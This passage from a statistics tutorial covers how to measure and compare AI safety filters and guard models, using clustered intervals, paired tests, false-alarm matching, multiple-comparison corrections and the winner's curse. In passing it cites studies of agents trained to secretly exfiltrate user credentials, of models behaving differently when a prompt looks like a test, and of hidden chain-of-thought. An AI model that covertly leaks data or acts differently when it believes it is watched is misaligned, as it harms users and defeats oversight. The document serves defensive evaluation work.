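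The adjustment can be large for one rate and negligible for another in the same study. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a filter that flags an AI agent's reply if it looks too much like text the agent has retrieved. The filter wrongly flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, or 36.5%. Treating the replies as independent would give a range of about 30% to 43%. Resampling the 24 request templates behind them gave 21.9% to 51.6%, about as wide a range as 40 independent replies would give.

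Some of that extra width comes from the mix of tasks, because Xiao's method let the share of each task vary between samples, and the filter flagged most replies that quoted or reused text but none of the ordinary acknowledgments. The filter detected 11 of 19 harmful replies, and accounting for clustering made almost no difference to the interval for that rate. The bootstrap gave 35.0% to 76.9%, and the ordinary formula gives about 36% to 80%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having so few harmful replies.

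### Choosing the right cluster

These methods correct only for the clusters the analyst defines. If the 60 seeds came from six attack techniques, with ten seeds each, the seeds would not be independent either. The cluster should be the largest group of trials that share something likely to affect the outcome.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) shows how a partial correction can leave some dependence between results uncorrected. Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often six language models avoided forbidden tool calls under three system prompts. For each model and system prompt, they ran 84 test prompts (42 scenarios in two wordings) three times each. Their main significance test pooled the runs as if they were independent. They acknowledge that this makes the test anti-conservative, meaning it underestimates the standard error and finds significant differences too easily.

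As a check, they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time keeping one randomly chosen run of each prompt. Of the 16 differences that were significant after correcting for multiple tests, 13 remained significant, and the other three were the smallest.

This check removes the dependence between repeated runs, but the remaining 84 prompts are still two wordings of each of 42 scenarios, and the same seven kinds of scenario recur in all six subject areas. The largest effects would probably survive a stricter analysis. With a safety reminder in the system prompt, GPT-5.2's rate of avoiding forbidden calls rose from 31% to 73%. If only the 42 scenarios counted as independent, that increase would still be more than four standard errors, while DeepSeek's increase from 21% to 38% would be less than two. This rough calculation ignores the gain in precision from using the same prompts in both conditions.

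The confidence intervals in the paper have the same problem, because each is based on about 756 trials, which come from running 84 prompts three times in each of three monitoring modes. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable difference between the modes in how often models attempted forbidden calls, so running a prompt in another mode is close to repeating it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of trials under the neutral prompt, with a published interval of 77% to 83%. If all nine trials of a prompt always agreed, the interval would be about 71% to 89%. The models' answers vary somewhat from run to run, which would narrow this wider interval, but the paired wordings would widen it.

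Other studies, such as *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), don't adjust for repeats at all. *MEMBRANE* tested a filter that learns from the messages it sees, using up to 15 random orderings of the same prompts, then pooled the results and compared the improvements with Wilson intervals. The largest improvement, 32 points on a combined measure of detection and false alarms, is far too big for the missing adjustment to matter. But the paper also counts a gain of 3.6 points as exceeding the interval, and that conclusion is less secure.

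### Too few clusters

Clustered methods estimate uncertainty from the differences between clusters, so they need enough clusters to measure those differences. In the table above, three of the 60 seeds contribute more than half of the total squared distance. Without the worst seed, the margin would have been 4.1 points instead of 4.7. With ten seeds, including or omitting a single hard one could change the margin severalfold.

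With only three clusters, the bootstrap does not give a valid 95% interval. If the clusters are equal in size, the chance of drawing the lowest-scoring one three times in a row is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the 95% interval runs from the lowest cluster's score to the highest. Three randomly sampled clusters all score on the same side of the true median 25% of the time, and the interval then misses the median. *Commutator Memory* (2026), a study of ways to steer language models, had 30 trials in three clusters. Its appendix presents the bootstrap intervals only as a description of the data, because three clusters are too few for formal inference.

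Even with 20 clusters, different methods can give very different p-values when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examined whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items with 84 generated answers each. For one effect on harmful answers, a standard large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, while the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The study attributes the gap to a few resamples with almost no variation in harmful answers, which made the estimated standard errors unstable. The effect kept the same direction in 99.5% of resamples, and the study treats 0.025 as its main result. The direction looks stable, but 20 items are too few to settle which p-value is closer to the truth.

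Analysts can partly compensate for having few clusters by multiplying the clustered standard error by a number larger than 1.96. Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error, gives multipliers of 2.00 for 60 clusters, 2.20 for 12 and 4.30 for three. The wider interval still doesn't account for kinds of request that the testers never wrote.

A test with one cluster can't support an interval. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to secretly upload a user's credentials, then tested a filter that inspects each tool call before it runs. The version they recommend detected 100% of the malicious calls and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. Another version missed two malicious calls and scored 99.94%, which implies that there were roughly 3,300. If those calls were independent, the recommended version's result would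 suggest that it misses fewer than about one in a thousand.

But every malicious call contained the same upload command, placed in a different conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore report no confidence interval for detection. They explain that the 100% measures how consistently the filter catches that one payload, not how well it catches others. The clustered formula wouldn't have helped, because with a single cluster the deviations from the average always cancel out and the standard error is zero. The false-alarm rate is better supported, since the legitimate calls include thousands of different commands.

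### Does a fixed benchmark need a margin of error?

Some testers may object that none of this applies to a fixed benchmark, because nobody drew B's 900 messages from a larger pool and a deterministic filter will flag the same 798 tomorrow. The score on this benchmark is exactly 88.7%, so there is no sampling error to estimate. In Miller's formula, the variation between questions drops out if the questions never change, leaving only the randomness within each question, which is zero for a deterministic filter.

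The objection is correct when the question is only about those 900 messages. If a contract requires a filter to flag at least 85% of a specified list, B has met the requirement, and it does not matter that its interval extends down to 84%. Similarly, a regression check can confirm that an update has lost detections without a p-value.

It stops being correct once someone uses the score to describe harmful messages in general. Another 60 seeds written in the same way would have produced a different score, and the clustered margin estimates how different. Miller makes this explicit by treating a test's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of possible questions.

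That assumption is doubtful for filter tests, because testers write their seeds or take them from public datasets instead of sampling them at random. The most natural super-population for the invented test is the set of seeds that the same testers might have written by the same method. An interval for that set doesn't cover what real attackers send. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models that defend against online manipulation, resamples its 20 families of scenarios and warns that the resulting intervals aren't guarantees about deployment. Xiao likewise limits the intervals to the tasks constructed for the study. The 4.7-point margin is therefore closer to a minimum for the uncertainty in B's live detection rate.

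A test can also contain both fixed and sampled parts. B scans exactly three message roles, and all three are in the test, so repeating the test would use the same roles with new seeds. The bootstrap therefore resamples the seeds and keeps the roles fixed. If it resampled the roles too, some samples would contain only tool messages, and the interval would include variation that repeating the test could not produce.

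## Comparing two configurations

In the invented test, configuration B flagged 798 of the 900 harmful messages in the scanned roles and configuration A flagged 747, a gap of 51 messages, or 5.7 percentage points. The p-value for that gap is 0.0006, 0.13 or 0.02, depending on the method used. Only the method that gives 0.02 accounts for both the clustering and the fact that the two configurations received the same messages.

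### Three ways to average

B's 88.7% is a pooled rate, calculated by dividing all flags by all trials. The testers could also calculate a rate for each cell and average the three (99%, 95% and 72%), or calculate a rate for each seed and average the 60 rates. All three methods give 88.7% here because every cell has 300 trials and every seed has 15. If the cells or seeds had unequal numbers of trials, the results could differ.

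Changing the mix of test messages can change B's overall detection rate even though the filter stays the same. If the testers had sent B 900 user messages instead of 300, and it had still flagged 99% of them, the pooled rate would be 92.8%, while the mean of the cell rates would still be 88.7%. If they had instead written 25 rewordings rather than five for ten of the seeds that B never misses, the pooled rate and the mean of the cell rates would both be 93.2%, and only the mean of the seed-level rates would stay at 88.7%.

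The pooled rate is the share of all these trials that the filter flagged, so it gives the most weight to the kinds of trials the testers produced most. The mean of the cell rates gives the three roles equal weight. The mean of the seed-level rates estimates how often the filter would catch a new request written in the same way, so it is the natural choice for generalizing beyond these 60 requests. None of the three reflects the mix of messages in live traffic.

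Pooled rates are especially risky when two configurations were tested on different mixes of message roles. If A's 900 trials had been 600 user messages, 150 assistant messages and 150 tool messages, its rates for each role would have given a pooled rate of 90.0%. If B's had been 150 user messages, 150 assistant messages and 600 tool messages, its pooled rate would have been 80.3%. A would look almost ten points better even though B is better in every role, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

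Goehausen and Sousa (2026) had a similar problem in *Gate AI*, where they evaluated their own jailbreak detector on 16 public datasets, some entirely harmful and some entirely harmless. They report both the pooled score and the unweighted mean over datasets, because the large datasets dominate the pooled score. If the unweighted mean is much lower than the pooled score, the detector is doing well on a few large datasets and badly on small ones.

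### Three tests of the same gap

The textbook method for comparing two percentages is the two-proportion z-test. It divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (*p*_B − *p*_A) / √( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B) )

Here *p* is the combined rate for both configurations, 1,545 out of 1,800, or 85.8%. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, z is about 3.4 and the p-value is about 0.0006. But the formula treats all 1,800 trials as independent, although they come from 60 seeds.

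Applying the design effect of 5.2 to both configurations multiplies the standard error by √5.2, to 3.7 points. As a result, z falls to 1.5 and the p-value rises to 0.13. This correction is right for two configurations tested on separate sets of seeds, but A and B were tested on the same seeds.

In a paired analysis, the analyst subtracts A's detection rate from B's for each seed. If B caught 14 of a seed's 15 messages and A caught 12, the difference for that seed is 13.3 points. The 60 differences average 5.7 points. If their standard deviation is 18 points, the standard error is 18/√60, or 2.3 points. The average difference is then 2.4 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.02.

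| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for B's advantage | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 independent trials | 1.6 points | 2.5 to 8.9 points | 0.0006 |
| Design effect of 5.2, no pairing | 3.7 points | −1.7 to 13.0 points | 0.13 |
| 60 seed-level differences | 2.3 points | 1.0 to 10.3 points | 0.02 |

Pairing helps because some seeds are hard for both configurations. A hard seed lowers A's score and B's score together, so it adds a lot of variation to each score but much less to the difference between them. Miller gives the general rule:

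variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Without pairing, the seed-level differences in the invented test would have a standard deviation of about 29 points. A standard deviation of 18 points implies that A's and B's seed-level rates correlate at about 0.6, which is plausible for two versions of one filter. If the two filters tended to miss quite different requests, pairing would help little.

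Here, ignoring the clusters overstates the evidence for B, while ignoring the pairing understates it. The paired analysis also requires weaker assumptions, because only the 60 seeds must be independent and the 15 trials within a seed can have any pattern of agreement.

The standard deviation of 18 points is an assumption, and the conclusion is fairly sensitive to it. At 22 points, the p-value would be about 0.05. A team with real data would calculate it from its own 60 differences. If the seeds had unequal numbers of trials, Miller's clustered formula would also work on the trial-by-trial differences, though it gives more weight to seeds with more trials. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) offers a model-based alternative that estimates one typical level of agreement for all clusters. This is only an approximation when some seeds' rewordings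 are much more alike than others'.

A permutation test is a useful check when a few seeds have very large differences. The analyst flips a coin for each seed and, on heads, swaps A's results with B's. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often a gap of 5.7 points or more, in either direction, occurs when the labels A and B are arbitrary.

### McNemar's test on single messages

For one role, the testers can compare the two configurations message by message. These are the 300 harmful user messages:

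| | B flagged | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 289 | 2 |
| A missed | 8 | 1 |

McNemar's test uses only the ten messages on which A and B disagreed, because the 289 that both caught and the one that both missed don't help to decide which configuration is better. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of eight or more favoring a given configuration would be 5.5%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to an exact p-value of about 0.11.

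*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the exact version for detecting whether a cheaper way of running a language model has made it worse. The paper tests only for a loss, so it doesn't double the probability. This is legitimate if the team chooses the direction before seeing the results. An analyst who reported 0.055 after choosing the direction because B was ahead would somewhat overstate the evidence.

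Matching the results also shows how much two configurations disagree, which the totals don't show. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed language models with their originals across 1,707 combinations of model and task. The share of items on which the two models disagreed was typically about five times the difference in their scores. In 145 combinations the scores were identical, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. Two filter configurations with equal detection rates may likewise miss different messages.

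McNemar's test has the same weakness as the z-test because it assumes that the pairs are independent, as Kübler and colleagues state. The 300 user messages are five rewordings each of 60 seeds, so the eight messages that only B caught might all come from two seeds. If the two that only A caught came from a third seed, the evidence would be two seeds against one, which is too little to show that B is better.

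*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, correctly accounts for repeated runs of the same scenario. It has 60 scenarios, each run three times. In one comparison, the two systems had different results in 36 of the 180 paired runs, with one system passing 21 of those and the other passing 15. McNemar's test on those runs would give a p-value of about 0.4. The published analysis instead treats the 60 scenarios as the independent units and gets 0.52. Neither result is statistically significant, but with a more lopsided split, the two methods might have led to different conclusions.

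### From a p-value to live detection

The paired p-value of 0.02 is evidence that B would also beat A on other seeds the same testers might write, with the three roles equally common, but not that B detects 5.7 points more of the harmful messages in live traffic. Of the 51 extra messages that B caught, 36 were tool messages. If live harmful messages were 90% user messages and 10% tool messages, the same cell rates would give B an advantage of 3.0 points. Requests unlike the 60 seeds could even reverse the ranking.

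A small difference can have a very small p-value. Kübler and colleagues measured a drop of 0.79 points in the accuracy of a cheaper-to-run version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and their paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. The drop is almost certainly real, but whether it matters depends on what the model is used for.

### When a gentler filter has to be good enough

A large p-value does not prove that two filters have equal detection rates, because a small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two filters. The clustered but unpaired test of A against B gave a p-value of 0.13. A team that wanted to switch from B to A could report this as "no significant difference in detection", even though the test's interval includes differences of up to 13 points in B's favor. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, rejects treating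 an interval that contains zero as proof of equality.

A claim that two configurations perform equally well needs a margin, fixed in advance, for the largest difference that still counts as equal. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none included such a margin. The item-by-item results for the relevant tasks had not been released for any of the claims either, so readers could not run an equivalence test themselves.

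Replacing a strict filter with a gentler one calls for a non-inferiority test. Here the gentler filter may be better, equal or slightly worse, as long as it isn't worse by more than the margin. If *d* is the gentler filter's detection rate minus the current filter's, and Δ is the margin, the hypotheses are:

- To reject: *d* ≤ −Δ, meaning that the gentler filter is unacceptably worse.
- To support: *d* > −Δ, meaning that any loss is smaller than the margin.

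A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the gentler filter, which counts as too weak until the data show otherwise. A small test therefore favors keeping the current filter. An ordinary test favors the switch when it is small or careless, because it treats the filters as equal until the data show a difference. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a version of the non-inferiority test for clustered data in which both classifiers receive the same cases. It covers the detection rate as well as overall accuracy.

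Suppose the team runs B, finds that it annoys too many customers, and wants to know whether A still detects enough. It sets a margin of 5 points. In the paired analysis, A is 5.7 points behind B, and the one-sided 95% limit on the loss is about 9.5 points, so A fails. A would have passed if the team had picked a margin of 10 points after seeing the data, so the margin has to be set beforehand.

The margin should depend on how much harm the extra misses would do. B misses 11.3% of the test messages, so a five-point margin would allow a miss rate of 16.3%, which is over 40% higher. The same margin allows an even larger proportional increase when the detection rate is near 100%. Anthropic's assurance that the updated Fable 5 biology filter would still generally fire is a non-inferiority claim that doesn't specify a margin.

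Small margins need large tests. To have an 80% chance of passing a filter that is truly as good as the current one, with a one-sided 5% error rate, the number of seeds must be at least:

( (1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation of the differences / margin )²

With the 18-point standard deviation, the test needs 81 seeds for a 5-point margin and 501 for a 2-point margin. If the gentler filter is really 2 points worse, the 5-point margin needs 223 seeds, because only 3 points of the margin remain. The invented test had 60 seeds, too few for either margin. Singh found the same shortage in a comparison of two compressed versions of one model. Their scores were 0.58 points apart on 1,000 math problems, but their results differed on so many individual problems that showing they were equal to within 2 points would have required 2,730 problems.

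### Matching the false-alarm rates

B also flagged 40 of the 1,000 harmless messages, while A flagged 10. Lowering the threshold makes any filter flag more harmful messages and more harmless ones. B could therefore be the same classifier as A with a lower threshold, and every test above would still show that B detects more.

Companies sometimes lower the threshold on purpose to add a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 launched with a much larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model. Any extra detection from such a margin comes from the lower threshold, and the company could also have gotten it by lowering the threshold on a worse classifier.

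To find out whether B is the better classifier, the testers need the scores, not just the flags. They lower A's threshold until A also flags 40 of the 1,000 harmless messages, then count how many of the 900 harmful messages it flags. If A now catches about 800, B's advantage came from its threshold. If A still catches only 760, B is better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. The testers can also raise B's threshold until it flags ten harmless messages and compare the two classifiers there. The two comparisons may disagree, since one classifier can be better at strict settings and the other at lenient ones. The relevant comparison is the one at the false-alarm rate the operator is willing to accept.

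*BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic designs, compared general language models with a specialized sequence classifier. Under one way of interpreting its answers, Claude Sonnet 5 detected 83% of the hazardous cases but also flagged 38% of the harmless ones. The classifier detected 72% of the hazardous cases at its usual threshold, which allowed false alarms on only 1% of the harmless ones. When its threshold was set to allow as many false alarms as Sonnet raised, the classifier detected 99.8% of the hazardous cases.

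Comparing two filters doesn't always require matching their false positive rates first. In Young's test of guard models at their default settings, Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 82.0% of harmful prompts and 8.8% of harmless ones, while Nemotron-Safety-8B flagged 44.8% and 10.2%. Qwen3Guard did better on both measures, so a lower threshold can't explain its lead on those prompts.

Matching can also introduce error. A's 1% false-alarm rate is based on only ten flagged messages, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In *BioFirewall*, the 1% threshold depended on about four of the 362 harmless cases. Goehausen and Sousa matched their detector to each competitor's published false-alarm rate, but they chose the threshold on the same data they used for scoring, which they acknowledge slightly favors their detector. Setting the threshold on one batch of harmless messages and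 measuring on another avoids this bias.

Another gap in the invented test is that all its harmless messages are user messages. Most of B's extra detections were tool messages, but nobody measured how often B flags harmless tool messages. Matching the two configurations on user messages would leave that rate unknown.

Thresholds also go out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. In the main comparisons, the chance that a random harmful prompt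 scored higher than a random harmless one changed by at most 0.0058.

Checking only the ranking would have missed the change, and comparing flag counts from before and after the update would have meant comparing two different operating points. In the first phase of the study, resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target every time and required no new labels.

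### Punjabi's audit of five detectors

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) shows how much detection at default settings can depend on accepting false alarms. Punjabi ran five classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. The prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two public datasets for measuring how often AI systems refuse harmless requests. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

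Those prompts are hard cases, so the figures don't estimate false alarms on ordinary traffic, but they do show that the defaults represent very different compromises. Punjabi then recalibrated the classifiers with a method that sets a separate threshold for each prompt, using paraphrases to control the false-alarm rate. After recalibration, the false-alarm rates on harmless content were between 11% and 23%. The lowest default rate was 5%, so the method seems to have raised false alarms in at least one case while cutting them sharply in others.

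Detection fell much further. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the classifiers flagged between 36% and 100% at their default settings. After calibration, Llama Guard 4 flagged 42% and the other four flagged between 10% and 14%, roughly the rate at which calibrated classifiers flagged harmless prompts.

Part of the fall may come from the method, so it would be premature to conclude that four of the five can barely recognize a jailbreak. If the threshold for a harmful prompt comes from paraphrases of that prompt, the paraphrases are harmful too. A good classifier would give them all high scores, and the original would no longer stand out. A single threshold for all prompts, matched on a separate set of harmless messages, would rank the five more fairly.

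The method's guarantee about false alarms also depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of a set of items leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. This is a weaker requirement than independence, because exchangeable items may depend on each other. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, make the same assumption for their permutation test of whether changing a prompt alters a model's answers. In Punjabi's method, a harmless prompt and its paraphrases must be interchangeable, so nothing systematic can distinguish the original. With nine paraphrases, for example, the original would then have a one-in-ten chance of getting the highest score.

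Paraphrases can easily fail to be exchangeable with the originals. A harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program loses its alarming word if the paraphrase replaces "kill" with "stop". Language models may also write in a more uniform style than people do. If originals and paraphrases were exchangeable, the original's rank among its paraphrases would be evenly distributed for any classifier, apart from ties. In Punjabi's own results, the ranks were clearly uneven for all five classifiers, which suggests that the originals and paraphrases were not exchangeable.

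The wording in live use also has to match the wording in the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) covers a related case, where a team calibrates on questions written by people but a language model rewords the incoming ones. The standard guarantee then holds only under further conditions. A filter calibrated on users' own words could have the same problem if an agent rewrites their requests before they reach the filter.

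## Testing many configurations and categories at once

Operators often have more than two configurations to choose from, and they want to know how each one handles different kinds of harm. Suppose the testers try eight configurations instead of two, and their 60 seed requests cover five harm categories with 12 seeds each. Eight configurations form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in each combination of the three scanned roles and five harm categories takes 28 × 3 × 5 = 420 tests.

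When two configurations are equally good, a valid test gives a p-value below 0.05 about one time in twenty. If all eight configurations were equally good at everything, about 21 of the 420 tests would still come out "significant". A team that reported only those 21 would have a detailed and convincing list of strengths and weaknesses that were all due to chance.

### Family-wise error and false discoveries

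A family is a set of tests that an analyst corrects together. Corrections limit one of two error rates:

- The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the family. For *m* independent tests at the 0.05 level with no real differences, it is 1 − 0.95^*m*, which is 26% for 6 tests, 76% for 28 and almost 100% for 420.
- The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the findings. A study with no findings counts as zero.

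An analyst who holds the family-wise error rate at 5% will usually report no false findings. If the analyst instead holds the false discovery rate at 5% and reports 40 findings, they should expect a couple to be false. A particular list can contain more than that, because the 5% is an average over many repetitions of the study.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose a family has five tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034 and 0.30. Without correction, four of them fall below 0.05.

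The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, 0.01. Only 0.001 passes.

Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that test and all later ones count as not significant. Here 0.001 and 0.012 are below their thresholds, but 0.021 is not.

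The Benjamini–Hochberg method also sorts the p-values, but compares the one in position *i* with *i* × 0.05/5. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then counts it and all smaller ones as findings, even any that exceed their own limits. Here that p-value is 0.034, in position 4, so there are four findings.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
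|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.034 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Findings | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Papers often report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For the test with an unadjusted p-value of 0.012, the adjusted value is 0.060 with Bonferroni, 0.048 with Holm and 0.030 with Benjamini–Hochberg.

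Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, however the tests depend on each other. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. Its guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, where the tests tend to err together. A stricter version works under any dependence by dividing the p-value limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. For five tests the divisor is about 2.3, and only the p-value of 0.001 would remain a finding.

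### Tests that share seed requests

The 420 tests are far from independent. Configuration A is in seven of the 28 pairs, so if it does well on these seeds by chance, all seven comparisons shift in its favor. The same seeds also appear in all three roles, so a chance advantage for A in user messages carries over to tool messages. Tests in different harm categories use different seeds and are closer to independent.

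The expected number of false positives is still 21 under dependence, but they cluster. Some repetitions of the study would have very few and others would have dozens, many of them involving the same lucky configuration. Several wins by one configuration in related cells are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of wins in independent cells.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six uncorrected pairwise tests gave at least one false positive in 19% of repetitions, compared with the 26% expected if the tests were independent. Bonferroni correction lowered the simulated rate to 4.2%. The paper also compared six real models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One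 of those three differences was no longer significant under another reasonable analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

Bonferroni can be stricter than necessary when the comparisons are strongly dependent. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 comparisons. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which estimates the dependence from the data. In the invented test, the analyst would resample whole seeds, calculate all the test results together for each resample, and record the largest difference that chance alone produces. A difference would then have to exceed the 95th percentile of those largest differences to count as a finding. Arawjo advises using the method only with at least 30 items, so the 12 seeds in a harm category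 would be too few.

All these methods assume that each individual p-value is correct. The comparison of A and B in the previous section gave 0.0006 when the analyst wrongly treated the trials as independent and 0.02 with the paired analysis. If A and B are one of 28 pairs, Bonferroni's limit is 0.0018, so only the incorrect p-value would count as significant.

### Choosing the family

The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0018 for 28 tests and 0.00012 for 420, so the choice of family, meaning the set of tests corrected together, can decide whether a result is significant. An analyst who chose the family after seeing the p-values could often find one small enough for a favored result to remain significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by declaring its families before any p-values are examined.

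A sensible family contains every test that could have led to the same claim. If the claim is that at least one of seven new configurations beats the current one, the family has seven tests. If the claim is that the top scorer beats the runner-up, the family includes all 28 pairs, because any pair could have finished first and second. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests this way. Of its 16 main tests, seven were significant before Holm correction and six after it. Its 24 robustness checks form a separate family, so they don't make the significance thresholds stricter for the main tests.

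Young compared ten guard models, which form 45 pairs, so the Bonferroni limit was 0.0011. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, and its p-values against the other nine models were all below 0.001, so all nine differences remained significant after the correction. Correcting for only those nine tests would have been too lenient, because Young couldn't know in advance which model would come first.

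Chandrahas likewise corrected for all 36 pairs in a ranking of nine language models, although the question was only about the eight gaps between neighbors. Three of those eight gaps were not significant. The larger family did not change this result, because Chandrahas used the Holm correction, which tests the clearest differences first. The other 33 differences all passed, so the three close ones were tested against the same thresholds as in a family of eight.

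### Planned and exploratory comparisons

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira planned 18 comparisons, three pairs of system prompts for each of six models. All 18 p-values were below 0.05, and 16 were below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0028. The other two, 0.007 and 0.017, would have been significant under Holm's correction, whose last two thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05. The choice of correction matters less than the dependence between repeated runs, which makes the p-values too small. They also examined differences between subject areas and between scenarios, but left those p-values uncorrected and called the analyses exploratory.

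It is important to separate exploratory comparisons from planned ones because nobody can count the alternatives to an exploratory comparison. The analyst chose it after noticing a pattern, and would have noticed a different pattern if the data had come out differently. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied the Holm correction to eight highlighted comparisons between safety filters, and seven remained significant. Leong acknowledges choosing the eight after the main results were available, so the correction accounts for those eight tests but not for all the others that might have looked interesting. A team can still use such a finding as a hypothesis to test on new seeds.

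### Why the best score is too high

A team that runs no significance tests still has this problem if it picks the configuration with the highest score. Suppose 48 configurations all detect exactly 90% of harmful messages, and the team tests each on its own independent sample of 200. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. The highest of 48 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be close to 95%.

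An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for picking the highest score. If the winner flags 189 of 200 prompts, or 94.5%, the usual 95% interval runs from about 90.4% to 96.9%, which excludes the true rate of 90%. The winner's score tends to be too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in that score from the loss caused by not picking the best option. In this example the loss is zero because all 48 options are equally good, but an operator who expects 95% detection will get 90%.

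If the configurations really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average amount by which the best of *K* candidates overstates its true performance:

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × standard deviation of the measured scores × expected highest of *K* standard normal draws

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences. It is zero when all 48 configurations have the same true detection rate. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, equal to the standard error, reliability would be one half. The top-scoring configuration would score about 6.7 points above the average, and half of that lead would be real.

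Testing one candidate at a time can cause the same bias. Suppose an update lowers detection by 2 points, the standard error is also 2 points, and the team adopts the update only if it scores higher than the current version. The team will adopt it 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to raise detection by about 1 point on average.

Testing all 48 configurations on the same 200 prompts reduces the selection bias in the best score, because prompts that happen to be easy raise every score. With a correlation of 0.6 between the configurations' errors, the best would score about 93% instead of 95%. If all 48 missed exactly the same prompts, they would tie and there would be no selection bias. But the scores could still all be too high or all be too low, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it.

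*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for prompts that an automated search had tuned for 11 language models. The best candidate's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Part of that gap exists because the reference uses a softer rule for choosing among candidates. In separate simulations, the best score overstated performance more as the number of candidates grew.

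### A search over 48 guardrail configurations

Abdulkadir (2025) carried out a real search of this size in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*. Four optional safety instructions in the system prompt gave 16 combinations, and each was tested with no filter, a "mild" filter and a "strict" filter. All 48 configurations received the same 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. The study did not confirm the results on a fresh set of prompts.

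Abdulkadir reports that the strict filter reduced the success rate of malware requests from 48% to 38%. That 10-point drop comes from one of the 16 system prompts, the one with no safety instructions. The 38% ties for the lowest success rate for malware requests in the results. Across the 15 system prompts with results listed for both settings, the drop averages 2.7 points.

The filter settings are another reason to doubt the larger figure. The mild filter replaces a reply when the classifier's estimated probability of harm is at least 0.5, while the strict filter does so only when it is at least 0.8. Given the same replies, the strict filter therefore can't block more than the mild one, despite its name. Its better result without safety instructions, 38% against the mild filter's 44%, is probably due to random variation in the model's replies.

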